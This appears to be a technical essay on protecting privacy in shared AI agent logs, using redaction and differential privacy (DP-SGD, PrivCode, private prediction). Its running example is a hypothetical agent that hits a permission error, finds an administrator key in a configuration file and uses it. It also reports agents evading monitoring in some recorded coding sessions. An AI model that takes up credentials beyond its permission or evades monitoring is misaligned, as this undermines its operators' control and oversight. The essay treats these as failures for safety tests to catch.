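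Arguments and results contained most of the information useful to the attacker. With only the tool names, other metadata and the order of the calls, the attacker scored 14.53%, which is worse than guessing without the log. Adding the arguments raised the score by 13.18 points, and adding the results instead raised it by 10.01. With both, the score was slightly lower than with arguments alone. So the shop wouldn't gain much privacy by publishing the arguments and hiding the results, at least against this attacker. Publishing only the order of the calls looks much safer, but the tested model would then have no refund error or configuration file to read.

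The attack improved to 32.77% when the researchers linked all four trajectories from the same user. If the shop gives Dana the same surrogate, Maria Lund, in every trajectory, an auditor can combine everything she has asked about. A new surrogate for each trajectory makes linking harder, although a recurring distinctive detail can still connect them. However, the auditor can then no longer test how an agent treats a returning customer.

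PrivacyTrace has serious limits. Its users are artificial, and a language model that had read each user's full profile wrote the tasks. Real people might reveal more or less. The same model had instructions to keep personal identifiers out of the tasks, so the low count of 35 is weak evidence about a real log, where the refund agent's first call contains an email address. PrivacyTrace also tests no defences. The result is most useful as a rough estimate of what leaks from a log whose identifiers are already gone, and that leak is real but modest for any one trajectory.

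*Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (Ganev and De Cristofaro, 2026) explains that under European data-protection law, whether data is anonymous depends on three risks: singling out a person, linking records about the same person, and inferring new facts about them. The paper is about synthetic tables, but redacted trajectories can carry all three risks, so a company that shares such trajectories should probably assume they still count as personal data.

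### When redaction is enough

Redaction has nevertheless made available real trajectories that no other method has. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) published almost 18,000 coding sessions with 2 million tool calls. They ran a named-entity recogniser over the users' prompts and the agents' responses, and removed credentials with the scanner TruffleHog. Other researchers have since turned the sessions into interactive tests, used them to calibrate software that monitors agents, and estimated that agents seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9% of sessions, a figure they could not have obtained from an invented environment.

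But SWE-chat is an easy case for privacy. The developers had chosen to record their sessions and had already posted them publicly, so a missed name exposed little that wasn't already public. The shop's customers made no such choice. Baumann and colleagues' ethics statement also mentions only prompts and responses as cleaned text, whereas the administrator key in the refund case appears in a tool result.

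Credentials are easier to protect than people because their owner can cancel them. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey, of the company behind TruffleHog, reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 public datasets. Somebody had pasted one into a ChatGPT conversation, which became part of WildChat and ended up in 1,131 datasets. The company sells secret detection, so it has an interest in alarming numbers, but it checked that each credential worked. The company recommends replacing any exposed key, since this makes every copy harmless. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code in which 2,117 of 24,008 secrets in one type of agent configuration file still worked.

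If the shop cancels its tokens and keys before sharing the log, any copy that redaction missed does little damage. But the shop can't cancel a password that a customer typed into the chat, or a detail such as the lighthouse.

The remaining risk depends heavily on who receives the data. Hugging Face's guide to uploading agent logs, *Agent Traces*, tells people to review and redact logs before publishing them, and to keep them private if unsure what the logs contain. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions, took a stricter approach, deleting the sessions participants had uploaded and releasing none of the source sessions or simulated replays.

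The shop could keep its redacted trajectories on its own servers, let an auditor run tests there under contract, and release only the scores. If redaction misses the encoded email address, one person with a duty of confidentiality might see it. For a single trusted auditor, this is probably better than DP because the trajectories stay accurate and keep their rare cases. It becomes less attractive as more people need access, and the shop can't take the data back once it is public. DP is more useful in those cases because its limit applies even to details that nobody recognised as private, although it protects a secret less well if the secret recurs in many trajectories.

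## Who is protected, and how common a behaviour must be to survive

DP limits the effect of adding or removing one protected unit, and the company that holds the logs chooses the unit. The protection at ε = 1 therefore depends heavily on whether the shop chooses to protect one page of Dana's trajectory, everything she has ever asked its agent, or all the data from the shop itself.

### From a chunk to an organisation

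The smallest of these units is a chunk, a slice of one trajectory. Developers may want chunks because training on a 20,000-token trajectory in one piece takes a lot of compute. Ponomareva and colleagues explain that how developers split text into training examples largely determines the unit, because the usual training method limits the influence of each example separately. Splitting also makes the results look better, since the dataset then contains more records and each one is easier to hide. Ponomareva and colleagues consider comparisons between results for different units largely meaningless.

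Suppose the shop cuts Dana's trajectory into ten chunks and protects each at ε = 1. Ignoring δ, removing one chunk changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Removing the whole trajectory removes all ten chunks, so the factor can reach e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the trajectory has an ε of 10. To give it an ε of 1 this way, the shop would have to protect each chunk at ε = 0.1, which takes roughly ten times as much noise.

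A password that appears in only one chunk is still protected at ε = 1. Dana's name and refund request appear in several chunks, so they have weaker protection.

To save computation, many training programs join examples end to end and cut the result into equal lengths, which can unintentionally split one trajectory across two examples. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend turning this feature off when using standard DP training software, unless the developers adjust the privacy calculation.

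A whole trajectory is a more natural unit. Chakraborty and Gupta use a close equivalent in SYNAPSE, where one record is a request and the tools that served it. But if Dana has contacted the shop thirty times and given her home address each time, a guarantee for one trajectory protects the address much less than ε suggests. If the unit is the user, the two datasets in the definition differ in all thirty trajectories. Ponomareva and colleagues prefer this unit, or a larger one, for most real applications. In practice, a "user" usually means one account, so a customer with two accounts has an effective ε of about 2 instead of 1.

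People also appear in other people's records. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, give the example of an email in which Alice hopes that Bob's recovery from surgery is going well. If each email belongs only to its sender, it counts as Alice's data, and Bob has no guarantee that covers everything others have written to him. Ganesh and colleagues instead attribute each email to the sender and all the recipients. Their definition requires the output to have nearly the same distribution even if the text of every email involving Bob changes completely, as long as the list of who took part in which email stays the same.

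Because the list of participants stays fixed, the definition isn't guaranteed to hide that Alice and Bob wrote to each other. A stronger definition would compare the data with and without Bob and all his emails, but Ganesh and colleagues say current algorithms for it wouldn't scale even to modest models. They think an attack that exploits this gap is quite unlikely on realistic data, but leave the question open.

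For agent logs, I expect the harder problem to be identifying third parties. Emails have address fields, but no field in the shop's log lists Dana's brother, the retired ferry captain. A guarantee for one trajectory covers him if he appears in only one, and a guarantee for one user covers him if only Dana mentions him. If several customers mention him, both guarantees protect him less. To do better, the shop would have to find every person mentioned in the logs, and the difficulty of doing that is also what makes redaction unreliable.

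The largest unit is an organisation. If several companies pool their logs, each may want to hide its prices, its internal tools or the kinds of complaints it receives. SYNAPSE doesn't protect organisations in this way, since its released totals still reflect an organisation's overall mix of requests. Ponomareva and colleagues say that training a large language model under DP typically takes at least tens of thousands of units. A company can often find that many users, but it is much harder to find that many hospitals or businesses. If all the logs come from one shop, this unit is useless, because removing the shop removes all the data, and the output would have to be almost the same as if there were no logs.

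### Caps on each user's contribution

A customer with 5,000 trajectories is much harder to hide than a customer with two. Companies can deal with this by keeping at most k trajectories per customer and calculating the noise needed to protect a group of k trajectories.

*Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested such caps on emails from the energy company Enron. The median sender had 2 emails in the training data, the average was 13.2, and one sender had 5,049. By these figures, a cap of 2 discards at least 84% of the emails, and a cap of 10 discards more than half.

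Chua and colleagues then trained a small language model and measured its perplexity on other emails. Lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

| Cap on emails per sender | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.67 | 30.13 | 23.00 |
| 5 | 34.26 | 28.74 | 19.88 |
| 10 | 35.23 | 28.51 | 19.53 |

A higher cap supplies more varied text but needs more noise, so the best cap was 5 at ε = 1 and 10 at ε = 8. The choice of cap affected results much less than adding privacy did, which lowered them by 7 to 16 points. Keeping each sender's longest emails worked slightly better than choosing at random, but on a set of book summaries no selection method was consistently best. Chua and colleagues also tested a method that averages several records from each user during training, which avoids discarding records in advance.

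When each trajectory belongs to only one user, the shop can read the trajectories and choose which to keep, as long as its choice for each customer depends only on that customer's data. It could keep the trajectories in which a tool returned a permission error. This would make cases like the refund failure more common in the training data without weakening the user-level guarantee, but the artificial data would then overstate how often they happen.

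Caps are harder to apply when records belong to several people. In an example from Ganesh and colleagues, four people exchange five emails, and one person takes part in four of the emails. With a cap of two emails per person, they keep three emails and drop two, including the only one with three participants. Finding the largest set of records that respects a cap is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Their simple method adds records one by one as long as nobody exceeds the cap, and it favours records that involve fewer people. It was competitive with more elaborate versions in most of their experiments.

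That bias could be a serious problem for safety tests. A trajectory in which an agent arranges a meeting between eight people is a good test of whether the agent gives one person's details to another, but it's also one of the first that a cap is likely to discard. Employees who appear in many trajectories cause a similar problem. If one manager approved 5,000 refunds and counts as a participant in each, a cap of 10 keeps at most 10 of those trajectories, so the shop would probably have to leave its own staff out of the privacy guarantee.

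### When a secret appears more than once

Suppose the administrator key appears in one trajectory. Let p be the probability that the key would appear anywhere in the published data if the shop ran the same procedure without that trajectory. By the definition of DP, the probability with the trajectory is at most

$$e^{\varepsilon} p + \delta .$$

If the key consists of 20 random letters and digits, p is practically zero and the bound is about δ, or one in a million at δ = 10⁻⁶. A large artificial dataset may contain a short customer ID such as C-4471 by chance, so p can be high, but the ID's appearance then reveals little.

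Now suppose that k trajectories contain the key. Let P₀ = p be the probability that it appears when the shop removes all of them, and let Pⱼ be the probability when j of them remain. Each added trajectory can raise the probability by the same rule, so

$$P_j \le e^{\varepsilon} P_{j-1} + \delta .$$

Applying this twice gives e^(2ε)p + (e^ε + 1)δ. After k steps, the δ terms form a geometric series:

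$$P_k \le e^{k\varepsilon} p + \delta \, \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1} .$$

This is the general group-privacy bound. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the second term is about 0.013 for k = 10, so a key that nobody could have guessed has at most a 1.3% chance of appearing. For k = 15 the term is 1.9, which doesn't limit the probability because it is above 1. A key that a support team uses every day could easily appear in 15 trajectories, so a guarantee for single trajectories may not protect it. The same calculation applies to users if the key appears in the data of 15 customers.

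The formula holds for every DP procedure, but a particular procedure may do much better. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, analysed the standard method of training under DP, using an example with 2,000 training steps that each used about 1% of the records. With δ fixed at 10⁻⁶, ε grew almost in proportion to group size, up to groups of about 50. Under a general bound, ε grew exponentially over the same range, and at the lowest noise level a common software library gave an infinite ε for groups of nine or more.

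This could make a large difference for the administrator key. If ε grew from 1 to 15 for 15 trajectories while δ stayed at 10⁻⁶, the bound would be 3.3 million times p, plus one in a million. A long random key would still be well protected, because p is so small that the first term is negligible. A password like "lamp2024" might not be, because if the generator had a one-in-a-million chance of inventing it, the bound would again exceed 1.

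For a key that occurs in thousands of trajectories, even this kind of accounting is unlikely to help, and the shop should remove the key first. It can search the logs for keys listed in its credential store. Searching for any string that recurs in many trajectories is riskier, because adding one trajectory could push a string over the limit for removal and change every other trajectory that contains it. The privacy calculation would have to account for that. The shop can also plant fake keys in a test copy of the logs and check whether any appear in the output, although finding none wouldn't prove that real keys are safe.

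### Why rare failures disappear

The same bound applies to behaviour that testers want to see. Suppose the synthetic data would have a 1% chance of showing an agent misusing an administrator key even if no agent had done so in the logs. At ε = 1, ignoring δ, one real case can raise that chance to at most about 2.7%, and three cases can raise it to at most about 20%. A procedure that reliably reproduced rare failures could also reproduce leaked secrets, because both occur in only a few trajectories.

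To see how common a behaviour must be, it helps to look at a simpler problem. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, study procedures that publish items from a private dataset, such as search queries, and never invent any. They calculate the highest probability with which such a procedure can publish an item when each user contributes only one. In the special case of ordinary (ε, δ)-DP, with δ = 10⁻⁶, their formula gives these limits:

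| Users who have the item | Highest probability at ε = 1 | Highest probability at ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.001% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.009% | 98.5% |
| 10 | 1.3% | 100% |
| 14 | 70% | 100% |
| 16 | 96% | 100% |

A behaviour that a generator would never produce by itself needs 109 cases at ε = 0.1, about 14 at ε = 1 and 5 at ε = 4 to have a better than even chance of appearing. These are the lowest possible figures, because the procedure uses its whole privacy budget to decide which items to publish. A generator also has to learn how customers write, what the tools return and how refunds work, so it will probably need many more cases.

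The table also shows that the warning about shared keys is realistic. The best procedure at ε = 1 satisfies the definition of DP, yet it would publish a key held by 15 users 89% of the time.

The cases don't have to be identical. If fourteen agents each ran into a permission error, looked for another credential and used it, a generator might learn that pattern even if the customers, files and tools were different. It would lose the details of any one case, as privacy requires. I don't know how similar the cases have to be for a language model to learn them as one behaviour, and the simpler problem doesn't help here because its items are either the same or different.

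A modern language model may also produce the failure without learning it from the logs. If a generator with a DP guarantee produces it once in 10,000 trajectories, a tester can generate a million and search for the hundred or so that contain it, without using any more of the privacy budget. These could supply plenty of replay tests. But the tester couldn't tell from them whether the shop's agent had ever behaved this way, because one real case could have raised the rate from 1 in 10,000 to at most about 2.7 in 10,000.

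There is little experimental evidence on rare tool use. SYNAPSE generates no requests for a tool whose noisy count falls below a threshold. At ε = 4, for tools with no records, the share of queries with a correct tool among the top five fell by about two percentage points on its main catalogue but rose by about three on a second catalogue. The first result has a large uncertainty and is weak evidence of whether noise hides rare events, since these tools had no events to hide and fell in the ranking only because others moved above them.

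Chua and colleagues tested an algorithm that compares, at each training step, how each user's data would change the model. If most of these changes are similar, it discards the outliers and adds less noise to the rest; otherwise, it stops. The theory behind it assumes that all records come from the same distribution, which the researchers found could be too restrictive for real data. Even if the assumption held well enough, discarding outliers seems like a bad way to prepare data for safety tests, because a customer whose agent misused a key may well be an outlier.

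### Ways to keep rare cases

The simplest way to cover rare cases is to write them by hand. An engineer who knows about the refund incident can write a new one with an invented customer, a failing token and an exposed key. This is probably the best option for testing whether agents misuse credentials. But people write differently when they know it's for a dataset. Ponomareva and colleagues expect contractors' recorded conversations with an AI assistant to be more uniform, articulate and self-censored than those of real users.

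A hand-written case based on a real incident also has no DP guarantee, because its author read the log. If the shop publishes it with the artificial data, the guarantee no longer covers the trajectory that inspired it. This may be harmless in the refund case, since a failing token reveals nothing about Dana, but it would be riskier if the failure depended on her unusual medical condition.

The shop could instead ask Dana for permission to use her trajectory. If she agrees, it can redact the trajectory and publish it separately, and the guarantee for customers who don't appear in it stays the same. This preserves the real sequence of events, which DP or an engineer's memory might not. However, Dana can't consent for her brother, and someone at the shop has to read the logs to find her case. People who agree may also differ from those who refuse, as OpenAI suspects of the volunteers in WildChat,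 so incidents collected this way would be useful for tests but not for estimating rates.

Pooling more data helps meet the bound, because the bound depends on the number of cases and not on their share of the logs. Suppose a failure happens once in 100,000 trajectories. A company with 100,000 trajectories would expect one case, which is far too few at ε = 1. With 1.4 million, it would expect 14. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend setting δ below one divided by the number of units, so δ has to shrink as the pool grows. In this example, that raises the requirement only to about 16 cases.

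Many companies would have to pool with others to reach such numbers, and SYNAPSE is one design for doing so without sharing logs. Its experiments simulated the companies by dividing a single dataset into five parts, so they didn't test the effect of real differences between companies. One company's agent might misuse a key in a configuration file, while another's might misuse a colleague's login. If the generator learns these as separate behaviours, pooling barely increases the number of cases of each.

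## Fine-tuning a generator with noisy gradients

The shop needs to learn from fourteen cases of key misuse without reproducing any of them. The most established option is DP fine-tuning, which further trains a language model, already trained on public text, on the private trajectories and adds noise at every step. Kurakin and Ponomareva made their artificial film reviews this way. Ponomareva and colleagues say it produces the best synthetic text when there is enough private data and computing power.

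### How one training step works

A language model has millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. For each training example, a program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each parameter to make the example more likely. Ordinary training averages the gradients over a batch of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction of the average. Nothing limits the size of each gradient, so an unusual string such as the administrator key can have a large influence on the parameters.

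DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) limits that influence. Suppose the shop treats each trajectory as one record. In every training step, its program does the following:

1. It picks a random batch, including each trajectory with the same small probability q.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each trajectory in the batch.
3. It clips the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a limit C to length C.
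4. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every entry of the sum, and divides by the average batch size B.
5. It changes the parameters by a small multiple η of the result.

If θ stands for the parameters and gᵢ for the gradient of trajectory i, the update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \frac{g_i}{\max(1, \lVert g_i \rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right).$$

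The last term is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC, drawn separately for each parameter. With C = 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is. Dana's trajectory can therefore change the sum by at most C in any step, and the noise makes a change of that size hard to detect.

After the last training step, the shop prompts the model to write new trajectories. This is post-processing, so the shop can generate as many as it likes without weakening the privacy guarantee.

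### What the budget depends on

A program called a privacy accountant keeps track of the total privacy loss. One common method, Rényi differential privacy, assigns each step a loss ρ(α) that depends only on σ and q. The number α is a setting of the accounting method. After T steps, the accountant tries many values of α and keeps the best result:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\alpha > 1} \left[ T\rho(\alpha) + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1} \right].$$

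The number of tokens doesn't appear in this formula. A 20,000-token trajectory uses no more of the privacy budget than a 100-token prompt, because clipping limits both gradients to the same maximum norm.

*PrivCode* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a generator of computer code on 19,551 records, with batches of 256 and 100 training steps. With C = 1 and σ = 0.63, this gave ε = 3.97 at δ = 10⁻⁵. A follow-up, *PrivCode++* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), trained for four times as many steps on the same number of records and needed only about 20% more noise (σ = 0.76) for the same ε.

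The number of records matters more. If the shop has a tenth as many trajectories, it can keep ε, σ and the number of steps the same by using batches of about 26 instead of 256. But it then divides the same noise by 26 instead of 256, so the noise in each update is about ten times larger.

The noise also adds up across parameters. In the *PrivCode* example, each entry of the averaged gradient receives noise of only about 0.0025. But if training adjusts a million parameters, the total length of the noise is about 2.5, while the averaged gradient can't be much longer than 1. Training still works because the noise points in a new random direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the useful part of the gradient points in similar directions from step to step. Developers often use LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a much smaller set of added parameters.

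### Why long trajectories are still hard

Long records are harder to learn from because every record has the same limit. A trajectory of 20,000 tokens can change the sum by at most C, while the same number of tokens split into 200 separate prompts can change it by up to 200C.

In that trajectory, the agent's decision to use the administrator key might take up 50 tokens, or 0.25% of the text. The gradient will mostly reflect greetings, order details and file contents. The shop could give the decision more weight when it calculates the gradient. This wouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee, provided the weights depend only on that trajectory, because clipping would still limit the size of the gradient. But the shop would have to know in advance which passages matter, and the generator would learn the others less well.

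Memory is a more practical obstacle. Training has to store intermediate results for every token or spend time recalculating them. To train on short pieces of code under DP, Liu and colleagues needed 24.4 GB of graphics memory for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 38.2 GB for a larger one, on graphics cards with 48 GB each. Trajectories of 20,000 tokens would need much more memory.

Developers therefore often truncate long records, as *PrivCode++* does. If the shop keeps only the first 2,000 tokens of each trajectory, it may lose the token error and everything after it. It could instead keep the 2,000 tokens around the first permission error. Neither option uses extra privacy budget as long as the shop chooses what to keep from each trajectory by looking at that trajectory alone. With the second option, the generator would learn what agents do after such errors, but not how the tasks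 began. That might be enough for replay tests if an engineer writes the openings.

### Noise makes texts shorter

Çano and Habernal (2025), in *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality*, measured what DP fine-tuning does to ordinary prose. They trained five models on interviews about causes of death, book summaries, and Reddit posts about mental health, then generated new texts at several privacy levels. The real interviews averaged 180 tokens, and the artificial ones had these average lengths:

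| Model (parameters) | No DP | ε = 10 | ε = 5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom (7 billion) | 184 | 116 | 65 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 177 | 123 | 96 | 71 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion) | 194 | 132 | 86 | 73 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 193 | 114 | 71 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 (14 billion) | 203 | 134 | 118 | 105 |

Across all models and datasets, texts generated without DP were 1.77 to 5.94 times as long as texts generated at ε = 1. The paper describes the smallest reduction as 77%, but a factor of 1.77 is a 44% reduction. Grammar and variety of wording also got worse, though usually by less.

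Tests that use the texts to train a classifier can miss this damage. The classifier trained on Bloom's interviews identified the cause of death with 88.7% accuracy without DP and 86.4% at ε = 1, even though the average interview had shrunk to 31 tokens. This was possible because more than 95% of the interviews name the cause. Book summaries almost never name the genre, and the accuracy of classifying them by genre fell from 35.6% to 9.7%. An artificial refund trajectory could likewise be useful for training a classifier because it mentions a refund and a token error, even if it ends before the agent's decision. Kurakin and Ponomareva's success with classifiers is therefore weak evidence that the method would work for trajectories.

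If trajectories shrank by the same factors, a 20,000-token trajectory would shrink to about 3,400 to 11,300 tokens. Slight evidence supports a proportional effect, since the book summaries were nearly three times as long as the interviews but didn't shrink by consistently larger factors. However, even the summaries averaged only 495 tokens, so this is a very long extrapolation.

Çano and Habernal also trained with batches of only 8 or 16 records. DP-SGD adds noise once per batch, so larger batches usually make better use of the same privacy budget, and the small batches may explain some of the shortening. They used only automatic measures of quality and didn't investigate why the texts got shorter. The shop could prevent early endings by making the model continue until it writes a final outcome. This wouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee, but the model might fill the extra space with repetition.

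### Code that has to run

Computer code is a closer comparison to tool calls, because a single wrong name can stop a program. PrivCode, the system in the first of the two papers by Liu and colleagues, trains in two stages. The first uses DP-SGD on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters, and adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}.$$

The first term is the usual loss, which measures how poorly the model predicts the private code. The second measures how far the model's predictions for structural tokens, such as those that define functions and loops, have moved from those of the original public model. A large λ helps prevent the noise from damaging the syntax the model had already learned. λ starts at 1,000 and falls during training, although under the reported settings it would still end at about 450. The structural tokens come from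 private code, but the privacy guarantee still holds because DP-SGD clips the gradient of the whole expression and adds noise to it.

The second stage uses only the small model's output. Liu and colleagues generated 55,500 programs and ran them, and 57% worked. Another language model described each working program in words, and they kept the program only if the description was close enough to the original prompt. They then trained a larger model, this time without noise, on the 15,311 programs that passed both checks (27.6% of those generated).

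PrivCode protects only the code and assumes that the prompts are public. In the shop's case, this would leave Dana's message about the lighthouse unprotected, because it is part of the prompt. PrivCode++ protects both the code and the prompts. During training, it compresses each private program into 768 numbers and teaches the model to reconstruct the program from them. It also pushes these numbers towards a standard normal distribution and matches them to a similar summary of the prompt. A developer can then generate a new program without a real prompt by drawing 768 random numbers from that distribution. Finally, a public model writes a prompt to fit the program.

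The following results show the percentage of programming tasks in three public benchmarks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the larger model, solved on its first attempt. All results with DP use ε = 4.

| Method | What it protects | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Nothing | 80.5 | 72.5 | 39.0 |
| DP-SGD on the larger model | Code | 59.8 | 58.7 | 22.1 |
| PrivCode | Code | 66.5 | 78.3 | 22.9 |
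| DP-SGD on the larger model | Prompts and code | 62.2 | 64.0 | 17.9 |
| PrivCode++ | Prompts and code | 68.3 | 68.0 | 21.6 |

Both systems did better than DP-SGD alone, but on BigCodeBench they remained far below ordinary fine-tuning. The accuracy lost by protecting prompts also depends on the model. With DeepSeek-Coder as the larger model, PrivCode solved 56.1% of HumanEval problems, while PrivCode++ solved only 41.5%.

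These scores measure programming skill, not resemblance to the private data. PrivCode beat ordinary fine-tuning on MBPP, but on Rust programming tasks the 7-billion-parameter model solved 47.0% before any fine-tuning and 44.5% after PrivCode. The programs treated as private were actually public and written by GPT-3.5, so they probably resembled code the models could already write. A shop's internal tools and policies would be less familiar.

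Liu and colleagues also planted five invented secrets, such as a password and an email address, in the training data. With 100 copies of each in both prompts and code, PrivCode at ε = 4 leaked up to two of the five, depending on the larger model, and PrivCode++ leaked none. This is encouraging because a guarantee for single records is very weak for a secret with 100 copies. But PrivCode++ leaked at most two even with the noise turned off, so some of the protection probably comes from other parts of the system.

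The most useful lesson for trajectories may be how much checks after generation help. In *PrivCode*, the syntax term added as much as 3.0 percentage points, while training in two stages added as much as 10.5. Better guidance during generation also helps a great deal. Only 34.4% of PrivCode++'s programs failed to run, compared with 93.6% without the 768 numbers. The shop could similarly generate the tool calls first, check them against the tool definitions, and have a public model write the customer's messages.

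The shop would have to choose the checks carefully, though. Both systems discard programs that produce errors, but discarding every trajectory in which a tool returns an error would throw away the refund case. Unlike a program, whose results appear only when someone runs it, a trajectory also contains the tool results, so the generator has to invent customer C-4471's order as well as the call that fetches it.

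### Cutting a trajectory into overlapping chunks

The shop can train on a whole trajectory in chunks instead of truncating it. With chunks of 2,000 tokens, each sharing 500 tokens with the next, a 20,000-token trajectory becomes 13 chunks. If each chunk counts as a separate record, the guarantee for the whole trajectory is much weaker, as in the ten-chunk example earlier. To avoid this, the shop can calculate the 13 gradients one at a time, average them, and clip the average once. This keeps the trajectory as the protected unit and needs only enough memory for one chunk, but the trajectory still gets only one clipped gradient. The method resembles the averaging across a user's records that Chua and colleagues tested.

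Chunks also break long-range links. Two tokens up to 500 positions apart always appear together in at least one chunk. At 1,250 positions apart they do about half the time, and at 2,000 or more they never do. Suppose the agent finds customer C-4471 near the start and issues the refund 9,000 tokens later. No chunk contains both calls, so the generator can't learn from this example that both must refer to the same customer. When it writes a new trajectory chunk by chunk, it may invent a different customer once the first is no longer in its context.

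The shop could start each chunk with a short list of facts from earlier in the trajectory, such as the customer ID, the open order and the failed token. The generator would have to learn to update this list, and mistakes in it would carry over into later chunks. Repairing a wrong ID afterwards would be easier than restoring the connection between a token error in one chunk and the search for another credential in a later one.

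Shortening the trajectories before training may work better. If the shop keeps only the tool names, a few important arguments and whether each call succeeded, 200 calls at 20 tokens each come to 4,000 tokens, which might fit in a single record. A public model could then fill in the messages and file contents without using any privacy budget. The result would keep the order of events from start to finish, but the wording and most of the details would no longer come from the shop's logs.

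## Generating token by token from noisy combined predictions

DP fine-tuning uses the whole privacy budget during training, and the model can then generate any amount of text without using more. In private prediction, an ordinary language model is given real trajectories and generates similar ones, and every token that draws on the real ones uses some of the budget. This requires no training, but long outputs use a lot of the budget.

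### Choosing one token

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, generate text as follows:

1. They divide the private records into separate batches of about s records each.
2. For every record in a batch, they write a prompt that contains the record and asks for another one like it.
3. The model reads these prompts in parallel. For each prompt, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit.
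4. They clip the scores, which means shifting them so that the highest equals c and raising any score below −c to −c.
5. They average the clipped scores over the batch and draw one token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely.
6. They add this token to the end of every prompt and go back to step 3.

If zᵢ stands for the scores from record i, the probability of choosing token y is

$$\Pr[y] \propto e^{\bar z_y/\tau}, \qquad \bar z_y = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \max\left(-c,\; z_{i,y} - \max_j z_{i,j} + c\right).$$

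The number τ is the temperature, and a higher temperature makes the choice more random.

The privacy comes from the random draw, which a language model normally makes anyway, rather than from noise added to the scores. Suppose Dana's trajectory is in a batch of 250, with c = 10 and τ = 2, settings that Amin and colleagues found to work well. Removing her trajectory changes each average score by at most 10/250 = 0.04, so each exponential changes by a factor of at most e^(0.04/2) = e^0.02. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 can contribute another factor of that size. The probability of any token therefore changes by a factor of at most e^0.04, or about 4%, which gives that token an ε of 0.04. This is the exponential mechanism, a standard DP method for choosing one item from a list.

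An earlier method by Tang and colleagues added noise to the probability of every token and then chose the token with the highest result. Amin and colleagues calculate that, at a comparable level of privacy and with 256,000 possible tokens, this method would have less than a 1% chance of generating 30 tokens without the noise corrupting any of them, even if the right token were always obvious.

### How far the budget goes

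Each record belongs to only one batch, so only the tokens from that batch count against it. If each batch produces r tokens, the guarantee for the whole output is

$$\varepsilon = \rho + \sqrt{4\rho \ln(1/\delta)}, \qquad \rho = \frac{r}{2}\left(\frac{c}{s\tau}\right)^2.$$

With the settings above and δ = 10⁻⁶, generating a 100-token prompt from each batch gives an ε of about 1.1, and generating a 20,000-token trajectory gives about 19.

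The shop can bring ε back down to 1 by using batches of about 3,800 trajectories. If it has 19,000 trajectories, it can make five batches. Each batch can produce 20,000 tokens, so all five can produce 100,000. That is enough for 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, or five trajectories of 20,000 tokens each.

This calculation assumes that every token uses the same amount of privacy budget and that the protected unit is one trajectory. Each trajectory's batch assignment must depend only on that trajectory. If the shop first tries out several settings on the real logs, it must count those runs toward the budget too. To protect customers instead of single trajectories, it could put everything Dana has asked into one prompt, since the guarantee covers a prompt's entire contents. But thirty trajectories of 20,000 tokens each would make a prompt of 600,000 tokens.

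Large batches also need a lot of computing power. Writing the five trajectories would take about 380 million next-token predictions, compared with 100,000 for ordinary generation. Each prompt would contain a real trajectory followed by what has been written so far of the artificial one, up to 40,000 tokens in total.

Private prediction may be the better choice when the shop has few records and needs only a few short texts. Amin and colleagues used private prediction to generate examples from 1,024 news articles at ε = 1, then put them in a GPT-3 model's prompt to help it classify other articles. With 16 examples, the GPT-3 model classified 80.1% correctly, compared with 68.1% when the examples came from a model fine-tuned under DP. But on larger datasets, the best fine-tuned generators did better.

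### Taking predictable tokens from a public model

Many tokens in a structured record are easy to guess without seeing any private data. Amin and colleagues avoid using privacy budget on them with the sparse vector technique, an older DP method for finding the first number in a sequence that exceeds a threshold.

The model also reads a public prompt, which contains no private records but may describe the required format. At each step, a program measures the distance between the public prediction and the average private one by summing the absolute differences in probability over all tokens. The distance is 0 if the predictions are identical and 2 if no token has a nonzero probability in both. The program adds noise to this distance and to a threshold θ. If the noisy distance is below the noisy threshold, the program draws the next token from the public prediction. Otherwise it draws a private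 token, uses some of the privacy budget, and adds fresh noise to the threshold.

Public tokens add no privacy loss, however many come in a row, because removing one trajectory changes each distance by at most 1/s, and the noise in the threshold hides that change for the whole run.

The comparison does make each private token more expensive:

$$\rho = \frac{r}{s^2}\left(\frac{c^2}{2\tau^2} + \frac{2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

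where r now counts only private tokens and σ sets the amount of noise in the comparison. With c = 10, τ = 2 and σ = 0.2, a private token adds five times as much to ρ as before. At these settings, the technique saves budget only if fewer than one token in five is private. A larger σ lowers the price but makes the program choose the wrong source more often.

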